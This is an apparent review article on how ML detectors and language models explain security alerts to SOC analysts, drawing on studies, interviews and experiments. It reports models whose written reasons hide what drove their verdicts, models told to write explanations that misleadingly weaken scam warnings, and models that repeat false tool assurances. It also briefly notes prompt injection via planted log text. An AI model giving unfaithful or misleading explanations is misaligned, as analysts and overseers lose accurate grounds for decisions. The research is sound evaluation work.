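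The scores cover only attacks a model found, so a model can score well by finding only the easy ones. Llama 4 Maverick got a perfect 5 for stolen data, but in the compact version of the logs it found only three of the seven thefts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found all seven and scored 4.

The scores also leave out false alarms, which were common. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 benign log excerpts from a public dataset, and GPT-5 flagged 12. Newer models have since replaced both, so these are not current error rates. The researchers examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, and 18 of them relied heavily on names. One was a scheduled task called clear_logs, which ran DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. The researchers checked that the reasoning was factually consistent with the logs, so these explanations could pass a grounding test even though the models had drawn the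 wrong conclusion from a suspicious name, as in sentence 4 of the example. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation.

Anand and colleagues cite *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) as showing that language models can help analysts, with limitations that depend on the model. A SOC testing a model on its own incidents needs a large sample to rule out rare errors. A kind of error that never appears in 50 summaries could still affect about 6% of all the summaries the model writes.

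### Editing the evidence

A tester can find out what a language model relied on for its own verdict by changing one fact in the input, seeing whether the verdict changes, and comparing the result with the reasons in the explanation. Tracing and entailment can't show what the model relied on.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

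Their method gives each fact two numbers. One is its effect on the verdict. If p is the probability of a verdict before the edit and p′ the probability after it, then:

effect = Σ over verdicts of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

The other number is how often the explanations name the fact as a reason. The correlation between the two measures fidelity to the language model. Suppose the model calls the laptop event malicious in 90% of runs before any edit:

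| Edit | Runs with verdict "malicious" | Effect | Explanations that give this fact as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the script backup.ps1 | 40% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Use a familiar server | 60% | 0.31 | 95% |
| Remove the download | 70% | 0.15 | 30% |
| Move the event to 14:00 | 88% | 0.002 | 90% |

The correlation is −0.41. The explanations nearly always mention the hour, which hardly matters, and often leave out the script's name, which matters most. Four facts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues combine data from many questions.

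Editing a log is harder than editing a question about two nurses because the server's address may appear in several records. If the tester changes only one of them, the model may react to the contradiction. The verdict also varies between runs, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

In *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 196 malicious and 200 benign scripts and asked them to point out and explain the malicious code. They then deleted the code each model had pointed out and submitted the scripts to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 security products. On average, 40.3% of the products had flagged the original malicious scripts. Deleting the code lowered this share by 23 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

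The amount of deleted code also matters. GPT-OSS-20B achieved the largest drop, 27.6 points, by deleting 29.4% of the lines. Llama 3.3 achieved a drop of 26.2 points by deleting half as many. Without a comparison that deletes the same number of lines at random, it is hard to know how much of the drop came from choosing the right code. The test shows which code affected the security products' results, but not which code the language model relied on or whether its written explanation was correct.

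### Comparing the text with the detector

When a separate detector produced the verdict, a tester can compare the explanation with the detector's feature attributions. The explanation should name the features that contributed most, state correctly whether each one raised or lowered the score, and not present anything else as the detector's reason. In the laptop example, sentence 1 names the top feature, but sentence 2 puts the hour first. The test is unreliable if the attributions are unfaithful to the detector or unstable.

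Giving a language model the attributions does not guarantee a better explanation. In the PowerShell study, adding SHAP values slightly increased the drop in detections for one model and reduced it for the other four. The SHAP values came from another detector that used records of events on the computer, whereas the language models read code. The researchers think this mismatch may have interfered with the models' analysis.

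A language model can also repeat the detector's evidence but reverse its meaning. An, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested this with scam messages in *Grounded but Misleading*. They trained a detector and used a version of SHAP to find the ten most influential words in each message. GPT-5.2 then wrote some explanations that supported the warning and others that deliberately weakened it. One message told the reader to update a suspended bank account immediately. The supportive explanation described the urgency as a common phishing tactic. The other cited the same suspension and request but attributed them to a routine security procedure.

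In the study, 28 people gave 252 sets of ratings to explanations of 18 messages. When the explanation used the detector's evidence, weakening the warning lowered the helpfulness rating by 1.41 points on a 5-point scale. The rating for citing evidence fell by only 0.39, which was not statistically significant. Two language models also rated the explanations, and the table shows their scores for the weakened ones that used the detector's evidence. "Interpretation" is the average of helpfulness, appropriateness and reasoning.

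| Score | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence | 3.66 | 3.44 | 4.50 |
| Interpretation | 3.12 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Gap between the two | 0.54 | 1.92 | 3.00 |

An and colleagues treat a large gap between an explanation's scores for citing evidence and for interpretation as a sign that it looks better supported than it is. But the language models' explanations have large gaps mostly because they scored low on interpretation, and they deserved those low scores. A perfect rater would also score them high for citing evidence and low for interpretation. The danger is that a developer might measure only whether an explanation cites evidence.

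The researchers told GPT-5.2 to weaken the warnings, so the study doesn't show how often a model weakens them by accident. Nine messages had supportive explanations and the other nine had weakened ones, so differences between the messages may have affected the ratings. Participants rated the explanations but did not have to decide what to do with a message.

The test used only messages that the detector had correctly flagged. With a false alarm, the calmer explanation would match the detector less well but describe the message more accurately. A SOC should therefore not require every explanation to justify the alert. If the records point to routine maintenance, the analyst needs to know that, as well as why the detector raised the alert.

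### Repeating another tool's mistakes

Language models in a SOC often read the output of other tools as well as raw records. In the October study *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models, including recent ones, handle false statements in tool output. The models had to find security flaws in computer code rather than explain alerts, but the problem is similar.

The researchers used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. An analysis program supplied notes about each function. In some tests, the researchers inserted a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and in others a false alarm that an existing check was missing. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

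False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. With true notes, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances about the same operations it detected 64%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two of the newer models, each lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the models. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

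The written answers show a similar pattern. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, as measured by a keyword search. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could spot most of the false assurances. Some models behaved differently, including an older Qwen model that disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

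In a SOC, a false assurance might be a note that a server is on the company's approved list. A language model could repeat the note as fact and recommend closing the alert. If a tester counts the note as a record, the explanation will pass the grounding test. Testers should instead treat another tool's conclusions as claims and trace them to the underlying data.

### Language models as judges

Reading explanations takes analysts' time, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge them. This works only if the judge has the necessary evidence. In the scam study, the judges saw the message and the explanation but not the detector's top words. GPT-5.4 rated how well explanations cited evidence, giving 4.89 out of 5 to weakened explanations written without those words but only 3.44 to those written with them. The score measured how well an explanation seemed to refer to the message,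 not whether it matched the detector.

Judges can also fail to distinguish between good explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly every supportive explanation a perfect 5 on every measure, so a developer couldn't use those scores to choose between two ways of writing such explanations.

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) developed a more detailed judge for SOC reports in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*. They began with a checklist drawn from official guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One item is whether the report gives evidence for each observation and the source of that evidence. When a language model applied the checklist directly, practitioners called its feedback superficial, so the researchers had a language model turn each item into specific questions about the report. For example, if a report attributes an alert to maintenance, the judge checks whether the timing matches the maintenance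 notice. A final step combines this detailed assessment with a simpler one.

Okada and colleagues found that their system matched experienced practitioners' ratings more closely than existing methods did. The system reads only the report, so it can check whether the report cites a log entry but not whether the entry exists. Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. When two experienced people applied the checklist to ten real reports, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item only a little over 60% of the time.

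Automatic similarity scores are even weaker evidence. The PowerShell study compared its explanations with reference texts using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. All five models scored between 82% and 85%. But a wrong explanation can closely resemble a correct one, as "the script sends no data to a server" resembles "the script sends data to a server", and the researchers acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture factual correctness.

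Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often text written by language models contains invented statements, how it changes investigation time and whether prompt injection can manipulate it. A judge model that reads the log also needs the prompt-injection test, because text that an attacker planted in the log can reach both the judge and the model that writes the explanation.

### Making the text more reliable

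Quoting log entries makes an explanation easier to check. An ordinary program can copy each entry into the explanation, with its time and identifier, so the language model cannot alter it. The program can also reject any claim that cites a nonexistent entry. This would stop the model from inventing a log entry for the payroll theft, but the model could still misread the download entry. Liu and Gao also found that printing the relevant line of code next to a false assurance did not help deepseek-chat detect the contradiction.

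For claims about totals or missing activity, a link to the query is more useful than a quotation. For example, an analyst who reads that no other machine contacted the server can open the query, see that it covered only the past seven days, and extend it to a year.

A separate check before the language model writes its answer can also help. Liu and Gao used one request to compare every note with the code and a second to reach a verdict from the results. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The Qwen model's gain, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant. In an initial test, rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's rate from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the increase was smaller, from 38% to 45%, and not significant. The separate check doubles the number of requests and can reject real warnings.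 In an earlier test, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of the true concerns in the notes.

Finally, the explanation should keep evidence apart from inference. The laptop explanation could have three parts:

- **Records:** At 02:04 PowerShell started get_keys.ps1, which contacted a server and downloaded 4 MB. A search of the past year found no other company machine that had contacted the server.
- **Detector:** The unfamiliar server added 0.30 to the score and the hour added 0.05.
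- **Interpretation:** The script's name may point to password theft, but nobody has examined the script or the downloaded file. A matching entry in the IT department's maintenance schedule would make an attack less likely.

An analyst who knows that get_keys.ps1 renews software licences can then reject the guess about passwords and still use the rest.

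## Interviews and surveys on what analysts need and distrust

Security practitioners who distrust machine-learning detectors complain about false alarms at least as much as about opacity. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seventeen described ways machine-learning tools classify events badly, and 13 described the tools as hard to use, for example because they couldn't tell what an alert meant. One manager compared the alerts to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what. The manager also said that customers annoyed by false alarms will throw a product out immediately.

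The evidence that false alarms matter more than opacity is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. In their count of the factors that influenced people's choice of tool, accuracy and usability came up ten times each, efficiency nine, adaptability five and resistance to attack four. Better evidence is that people said they would abandon a tool over false positives but not over missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them.

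Rules can also be opaque. Interviewees found a rule easy to follow if they had written it, but much harder if it was complex or somebody else's. The manager who made the "check engine" comparison described colleagues searching for whoever wrote a rule to ask what it meant. Still, only two of the 18 interviewees described rule-based tools as hard to use, while seven called them usable.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

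In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200.

Part of the disagreement is over what "false alarm" means. Some interviewees used it only for a detector's mistakes and counted benign triggers separately. In one example of a benign trigger, a SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. DROP TABLE is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to enter such commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection. Every time the shop sold a drop table, the SOC got an SQL injection alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded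 that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers, although they didn't count any alarms themselves.

An engineer can fix a false alarm by correcting the detector, but an analyst needs to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One SOC saw a flood of unusual network messages and later learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts. Another became suspicious when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, then realised that the customer didn't work on Fridays.

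Interviewees also complained about black-box alarms, but mostly not about machine learning. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. An incident responder said he couldn't "have really high respect" for alarms from commercial products that gave only a one-sentence description and kept the matching logic secret. The vendor could explain those alarms by publishing the rule, without using LIME or SHAP.

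### What practitioners want explanations for

Mink and colleagues described four forms of explanation to their interviewees and asked how each might help:

| Form | Thought it would help | Had met it before | To check the model | To understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5, counted together with history |
| Relevant history of the file, address or process | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5, counted together with features |
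| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence score | 14 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Ten people wanted explanations so they could check the model. A developer might look for features the model should not have learned, and an analyst might decide whether an alert deserved follow-up. A vendor may instead want to persuade customers. One researcher wanted to show customers evidence because it would make the results "more convincing", though it could do so even when the results were wrong.

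Nine people wanted explanations in order to understand what had happened on the network. They hoped that a model would point out patterns they had missed, which would shape what they looked for next. Nobody mentioned confidence scores for this purpose, and it is easy to see why: "90% malicious" contains no information about the event. (These are counts of people who raised a point in conversation. Someone who didn't raise it may still have agreed with it.)

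People disagreed about the value of confidence scores, even as a check on the model. One manager liked them because they are easy to explain to business staff, and suggested that analysts manually investigate anything below 70% certainty. A researcher said that a figure such as 72% makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer. The manager's rule would work only if the scores were well calibrated.

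Two participants set conditions on which similar examples they wanted to see. The "check engine" manager wanted examples from the past 90 to 120 days, because attackers' campaigns change. A developer wanted them to come from the analyst's own environment, having seen matches from everywhere confuse people. An engineer thought similar examples could also reveal missed attacks. If the model had cleared nearly identical traffic two weeks earlier, that traffic might have been an attack too.

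Even people who liked the explanations had worries about using them:

- Too much information could slow analysts down. They investigate before acting anyway, so an explanation that doesn't shorten the investigation is extra reading.
- A wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false positive. One analyst suggested a warning that the machine can be wrong, along with any evidence that points the other way.
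- Advice on what to do next could cause harm if it were wrong, or conflict with the SOC's playbook, its approved list of steps for each kind of incident.
- Explanations shown to customers could reveal a vendor's trade secrets, so one manager wanted to be able to redact them.

### Analysts' reactions to SHAP and LIME

The interviewees in that study mostly reacted to descriptions, but in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed ten people from one SOC actual alerts. One came from a written rule that fires when a machine sends more than 50 connection requests in a second, a sign that somebody is scanning the network. The other came from a neural network, and the researchers presented it in three ways: without an explanation, with one from LIME, and with one from SHAP. Each explanation listed the three features with the highest scores and described what they meant.

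The participants found the rule-based alert easier to understand. They thought the explained alerts gave a better overview of the data but required more knowledge. They saw no difference in how long the two kinds would take to analyse. They also felt that SHAP and LIME did not explain enough to support a decision. One participant was more enthusiastic and said the methods revealed features "I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work.

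That enthusiasm may have been misplaced. The second most important feature in the SHAP explanation was a time to live of 254, the counter that misled nPrintML and probably gave XSEC a shortcut. An analyst who has never thought to check a feature can't easily tell a new clue about attacks from a quirk of the training data. The three listed features also made up only about 5% of the total importance that the researchers printed above them.

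Eriksson and Grov found that many analysts wanted to understand the model as a whole, and in more depth than SHAP or LIME allowed. The researchers had expected analysts to want the machine learning hidden. When asked what makes a good alert, analysts said they wanted one that they could act on and that named the suspected technique. They also wanted information mostly unrelated to feature attribution: where the sensor sat in the network, how often the rule or model had been right before, and what colleagues had concluded about similar alerts.

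### How much detail is too much

Analysts in a later study seemed to want less information about the model. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 SOC staff on four continents (nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3). During triage, interviewees looked for a short summary, known signs of compromise (such as a blacklisted address) and the next step. Few mentioned using feature scores or uncertainty figures at that stage. Tier-2 analysts preferred a single account linking several alerts, while tier-3 analysts wanted to see the model's internal workings.

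The two studies are easier to reconcile if analysts need to understand how a detector works in general but don't want that explained in every alert. A SOC could describe the model's training data, inputs and known weaknesses in a document that analysts read once, and keep the alerts short. The participants and conditions also differed. Most of Eriksson and Grov's participants had master's degrees, and they compared two alerts at leisure, whereas Rastogi and colleagues asked about work under time pressure.

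Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust-explainability curve", on which trust rises with moderate detail and then falls as analysts become overloaded. But in their table of interview statements, average trust keeps rising with complexity, from 4.8 out of 10 for low-complexity explanations to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high.

The researchers left out some of the data for lack of space, so the missing statements might show it. They also assigned the scores themselves by interpreting people's statements, and they rated some praise for simple lists of immediate actions as "high" complexity. The table is therefore poor evidence for where overload begins, although overload is a plausible worry that some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees also raised. The survey doesn't help much either, because the paper doesn't report what percentage of respondents chose each answer.

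More worryingly, Rastogi and colleagues report that some interviewees would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases. The analyst did not account for the other 40%, in which someone might chase a false lead or close an alert about a real attack.

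### Decisions that analysts may have to defend

An analyst may override a system, or go along with it, for reasons other than trust. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 threat analysts, detection engineers and security chiefs. They found that when AI reduces the number of alerts, people instead spend their attention checking its confidence scores, highlighted features and evidence trails, work they call "explanation load". They also found that people alternated between deferring to the system and doubting it, and that the prospect of scrutiny influenced their overrides.

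University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a news item that an AI wrote and staff edited, describes a later stage of the project that included 32 interviews. Trust rose after visible successes and fell after errors. When people disagreed with the AI, their organisations relied on second opinions, dual approvals and written reasons for the override. People asked whether a decision was right and also whether it would satisfy regulators, lawyers and auditors.

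If such procedures require an analyst to justify overriding the system but not accepting its verdict, accepting is less work and probably safer for the analyst's career. Fear of blame can also lead analysts to escalate too many alerts. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at SOCs serving outside customers tend to report a lot of alarms "to be on the safe side". A researcher who saw only the escalations might mistake this self-protection for trust in the tools.

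### Larger surveys and their sponsors

SANS (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 444 security staff, 86 of whom were SOC analysts. It found that 79% used AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. Crowley (2026) concludes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that the biggest AI risk "is not a bad tool. It is an analyst who trusts one." The published figures don't include how often analysts accepted wrong output, so this is an experienced instructor's judgement rather than a survey result.

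A second SANS survey asked 536 practitioners about AI in security more broadly. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 40% named transparency and trust as a challenge, 38% named the effectiveness of vendors' AI, and 34% named invented output. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them. False alarms remain a complaint, and 43% wanted algorithms that produce fewer of them.

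Practitioners were more confident in letting AI classify threats on its own (49%) than in letting it triage (37%) or confirm that a threat was real (30%). About two-thirds said that AI had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, while 32% said it never had. Some of that 32% may have missed the AI's mistakes, since only a quarter of respondents tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught, and a team that doesn't track this can easily overlook an attack that the AI dismissed.

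Much of this survey evidence has commercial ties. Bromiley works for a security company, and SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors of the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft. The ties are closer in *Chapter 3*, because Darktrace sells AI security tools and published the results of its own survey. In that survey, 92% of respondents said they must understand how a tool makes decisions before they can trust it, and 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until explanations improved. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the AI's reasoning. People may find it easy to agree with all three statements, whatever they do at work.

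The interview studies have different sampling weaknesses. Mink and colleagues' sample included seven managers but only two people employed as security analysts, and nobody from mainland China or the European Economic Area. Alahmadi and colleagues reached analysts through senior staff, which may have made some analysts reluctant to criticise their employer's tools. Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to recruit others, so people with many professional contacts were more likely to take part.

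All these studies record what people say they want, which may not be what they would use. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that didn't improve their accuracy. The interviews by Mink, Alahmadi and Eriksson and their colleagues predate the spread of language-model assistants, which can answer follow-up questions and search the logs. Interviewees in the more recent *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* saw over-reliance on these systems as a central concern.

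### Matching explanations to tasks

The interviews do support a rough division of needs by task. The formats in the last column combine interviewees' requests with what follows from them, and nobody in these studies tested the full set:

| Task | Main question | Information needed | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Can I close this, or should I escalate it? | What triggered the alert, what the machine is for, recent changes, outcomes of similar alerts | A few sentences with the key records and two or three recent local cases |
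| Investigation | How do these events fit together, and did the attack succeed? | Related alerts, order of events, affected users and machines | A timeline that links to the original records |
| Threat hunting | Where else might this be happening? | The suspicious pattern, raw data, the detector's blind spots | A search that the hunter can edit and run again |
| Tuning the model | Why does the detector keep making this mistake? | Features it relied on, similar items with different verdicts, error rates over time | Feature attributions for groups of alerts, with examples |
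| Reporting to managers | What happened, how bad is it, and why did we act? | Effects on the business, remaining uncertainty, who decided what and on which evidence | A one-page summary with a simple timeline and a record of the decision |

The evidence on threat hunting is the most limited, because it comes largely from Rastogi and colleagues' interviews with four tier-3 analysts. Job titles also don't reliably indicate which task someone is doing. In a small SOC, the same person may triage an alert and adjust the detector on the same day, so the display should let people choose their task instead of setting the format by job title.

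The furniture shop's alarm shows how much the format can matter. Suppose a learned detector, not a written rule, had flagged the order. A triage analyst could receive either of these alerts:

| | Poor form | Useful form |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Web attack, high severity, 92% | Possible SQL injection: "drop table" in an order to the shop's website |
| Reason | "drop" +0.41, "table" +0.38, length +0.02 | The words match a command that deletes database records, but here they are in the product-name field: "oak drop table" |
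| Evidence | None | The full text of the order, and a database log that records no deletion |
| History | None | The shop sells drop tables. Analysts read and closed 37 similar alerts in the past 90 days |
| Next step | Investigate | Check the rest of the order for database commands, and escalate if there are any |

The numbers in the poor form could be perfectly faithful to the detector. An engineer would even find them more useful than the better form, because they would show that the detector reacts to the two words wherever they appear, and the engineer could retrain it to take the field into account. But the triage analyst would have to find the order, the product list and the earlier alerts before deciding.

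The useful form also carries a risk. An attacker who knows what the shop sells could hide a real command in an order for a drop table, and an analyst who has seen 37 harmless alerts might close the next one unread. The display should put the text of the order above the history so that the analyst sees the evidence before learning what colleagues decided about similar cases.

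## Controlled experiments on how explanations change decisions

Only an experiment can show whether an explanation changes analysts' decisions, since in interviews they can only say which explanations they would like. In two experiments on security tasks, adding explanations to a model's verdicts did not improve people's performance. In a third, web users clearly benefited from phishing warnings that gave reasons. The most detailed evidence from professional analysts comes from a Microsoft trial, which tested explanations and verdicts together.

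### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a detector gives verdicts on 100 alerts and gets 80 right. Three groups of analysts judge the same alerts. One group sees only the verdicts. The other two also get explanations, which make every verdict sound convincing for one group and help expose mistakes for the other.

| Group | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the detector | Analysts' accuracy |
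|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 72% | 76% |
| Convincing explanation | 72 | 16 | 88% | 76% |
| Revealing explanation | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88% |

The convincing explanations raise agreement by 16 percentage points but leave accuracy unchanged, because for every 100 verdicts, analysts accept eight more right ones and eight more wrong ones. The revealing explanations raise agreement by only four points but accuracy by 12. Both kinds of explanation might get similar scores on a trust questionnaire.

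Analysts' accuracy alone can mislead too. If the detector were right about 95 alerts and the analysts accepted right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, the convincing explanations would raise the analysts' accuracy from 79% to 86.5% but also double the number of wrong verdicts they accept. Researchers who test accurate detectors therefore often plant wrong verdicts, ideally both "malicious" and "benign" ones.

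### Adding an explanation to a verdict

Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, asked 200 people recruited online to sort 80 emails into spam and not spam (*Sage Advice?*, 2021). Participants saw the sender, the subject line and whether the email had a link, attachment or photo, but not the text. Every email came with a model's verdict, and most also came with SHAP values for three or seven features, in a graph or a table. One group had a model that was right 88% of the time, and another had one that was right half the time.

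Explanations made almost no difference to overall accuracy. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), the full project report, shows that with the better model, people were right 73% of the time without an explanation and 72% to 74% with one. With the worse model, they were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 57% to 58% with one.

Participants agreed with each model about three-quarters of the time, whether they reported high or low trust. Average trust was also nearly the same for the two models, although one was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. The agreement and accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 81% of the worse model's right verdicts and 67% of its wrong ones.

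When the better model wrongly called a spam email "not spam", people noticed the mistake less often with an explanation than without one, and the difference was significant for three of the four formats. Each person saw only one such email per format, so the result needs repeating. The researchers had also created the wrong verdicts by reversing right ones and leaving the SHAP values unchanged, so the values people saw with "not spam" were ones the model had calculated for "spam". The presence of an explanation may therefore have persuaded people more than its content did.

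Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, tested 139 people who knew about cybersecurity on blocking malicious internet domains with an AI's help. Explanations lowered participants' trust in the AI without improving their performance or making the task feel more demanding. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing how the AI separated good domains from bad ones raised doubts.

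If lower trust had led people to reject more of the AI's mistakes, their performance should have improved, unless they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. The experiment could have missed a small benefit. With two equal groups, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation.

Results from other fields are similar. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with reviewers. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and found that explanations had competing effects. They directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI but also made it seem more competent.

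### Microsoft's trial with professional analysts

Microsoft sells an AI agent that reads emails reported by employees as suspicious, decides whether each is malicious and writes a short reason. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 security analysts from outside the company judge 25 real emails each. He assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) got the emails in random order and no help from the agent.
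- The "blind" group (59 people) got the emails that the agent had flagged first, but nobody told them about the agent.
- The "aware" group (56 people) got the emails in the same order as the blind group, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono also told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst received one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. Bono replaced the agent's reasons for these emails with plausible false ones that didn't obviously contradict the content.

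Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, with an F1 score of 0.93 compared with 0.53. These figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it clears. If the agent performs as badly as it did with the planted errors, the F1 score falls to 0.77. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious instead of about 12%, the analysts find 3.1 times as many per minute as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of the original productivity gain to skipping the cleared emails and the other 17% to the verdicts, reasons and accuracy figures combined.

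In the experiment itself, the aware analysts judged every email. The table shows how often each group's answers matched the agent's. The control group did not know when its answers matched.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
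| "Not malicious", planted error | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so these rates correspond to about 26 of 56 aware analysts and nine of 52 controls. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

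The same deference also prevented many false alarms. In a queue with 19 correct "not malicious" verdicts and one wrong one, an aware analyst would raise about four fewer false alarms than a control analyst and miss 0.29 more attacks. At these rates, the deference does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the "malicious" verdicts, because the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. (The paper gives 2.8 and 1.9 seconds per email, but the times for the whole queue make sense only if these are minutes.) However, aware analysts accepted just over half of the planted false alarms. Each analyst saw only one, so the trial cannot rule out a rise of as much as 25 points in agreement with the agent's false alarms.

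The trial cannot isolate the effect of the explanations because the aware group received them together with verdicts and accuracy figures. An analyst who believes that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are correct has good reason to accept them without any explanation. The explanations were also in a separate text file, which some analysts may never have opened. In addition, the aware and control groups saw the emails in different orders. Comparing the aware group with the blind group would remove that difference, but the published breakdown of the planted errors omits the blind group. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require a fourth group that saw only the verdicts and accuracy figures.

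Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the outcome. But the trial has strengths that most studies in this field lack: random assignment, professional analysts, real emails and planted errors of both kinds.

### Closing "not malicious" verdicts without review

Microsoft's agent already closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts don't see them. Bono defends this partly by arguing that analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict usually agree with it, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Analysts in the control group also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. Even with an agent that missed 20% of malicious emails, Bono found no statistically significant difference between the shares of attacks caught under his proposal and by the control group.

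But even the aware analysts, who deferred to the agent more, found 54% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared. Suppose a company receives 100 malicious emails and the agent flags 80. If analysts review only the flagged emails, they confirm 88% of them and catch about 70 attacks. If they also review the cleared emails, they catch about 11 of the other 20, for a total of about 81.

If 12% of reported emails are malicious, finding those 11 attacks would also require the analysts to read more than 700 harmless emails. At the trial's pace this would take over 20 hours, and they would wrongly flag about 100 of the harmless emails. The extra reading might be worthwhile to a company that has just lost money to a fraudulent invoice, but a company that checks links and attachments automatically might reasonably decide against it.

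Closing the emails without showing them to analysts also removes the human check that could reveal a rise in missed attacks. If attackers find a style of email that the agent always clears, the analysts' queue gets shorter and their results look the same. A SOC could reduce this risk by having analysts review a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. The control group, which worked without verdicts, caught 83% of the planted misses. However, the trial did not test this kind of sampling, and a small sample would often contain no missed attacks.

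### Comparing explanation styles

A SOC that has decided to use explanations still has to choose a format. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triage 16 simulated alerts each, four in each of these styles:

| | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Confidence with optional reason |
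|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

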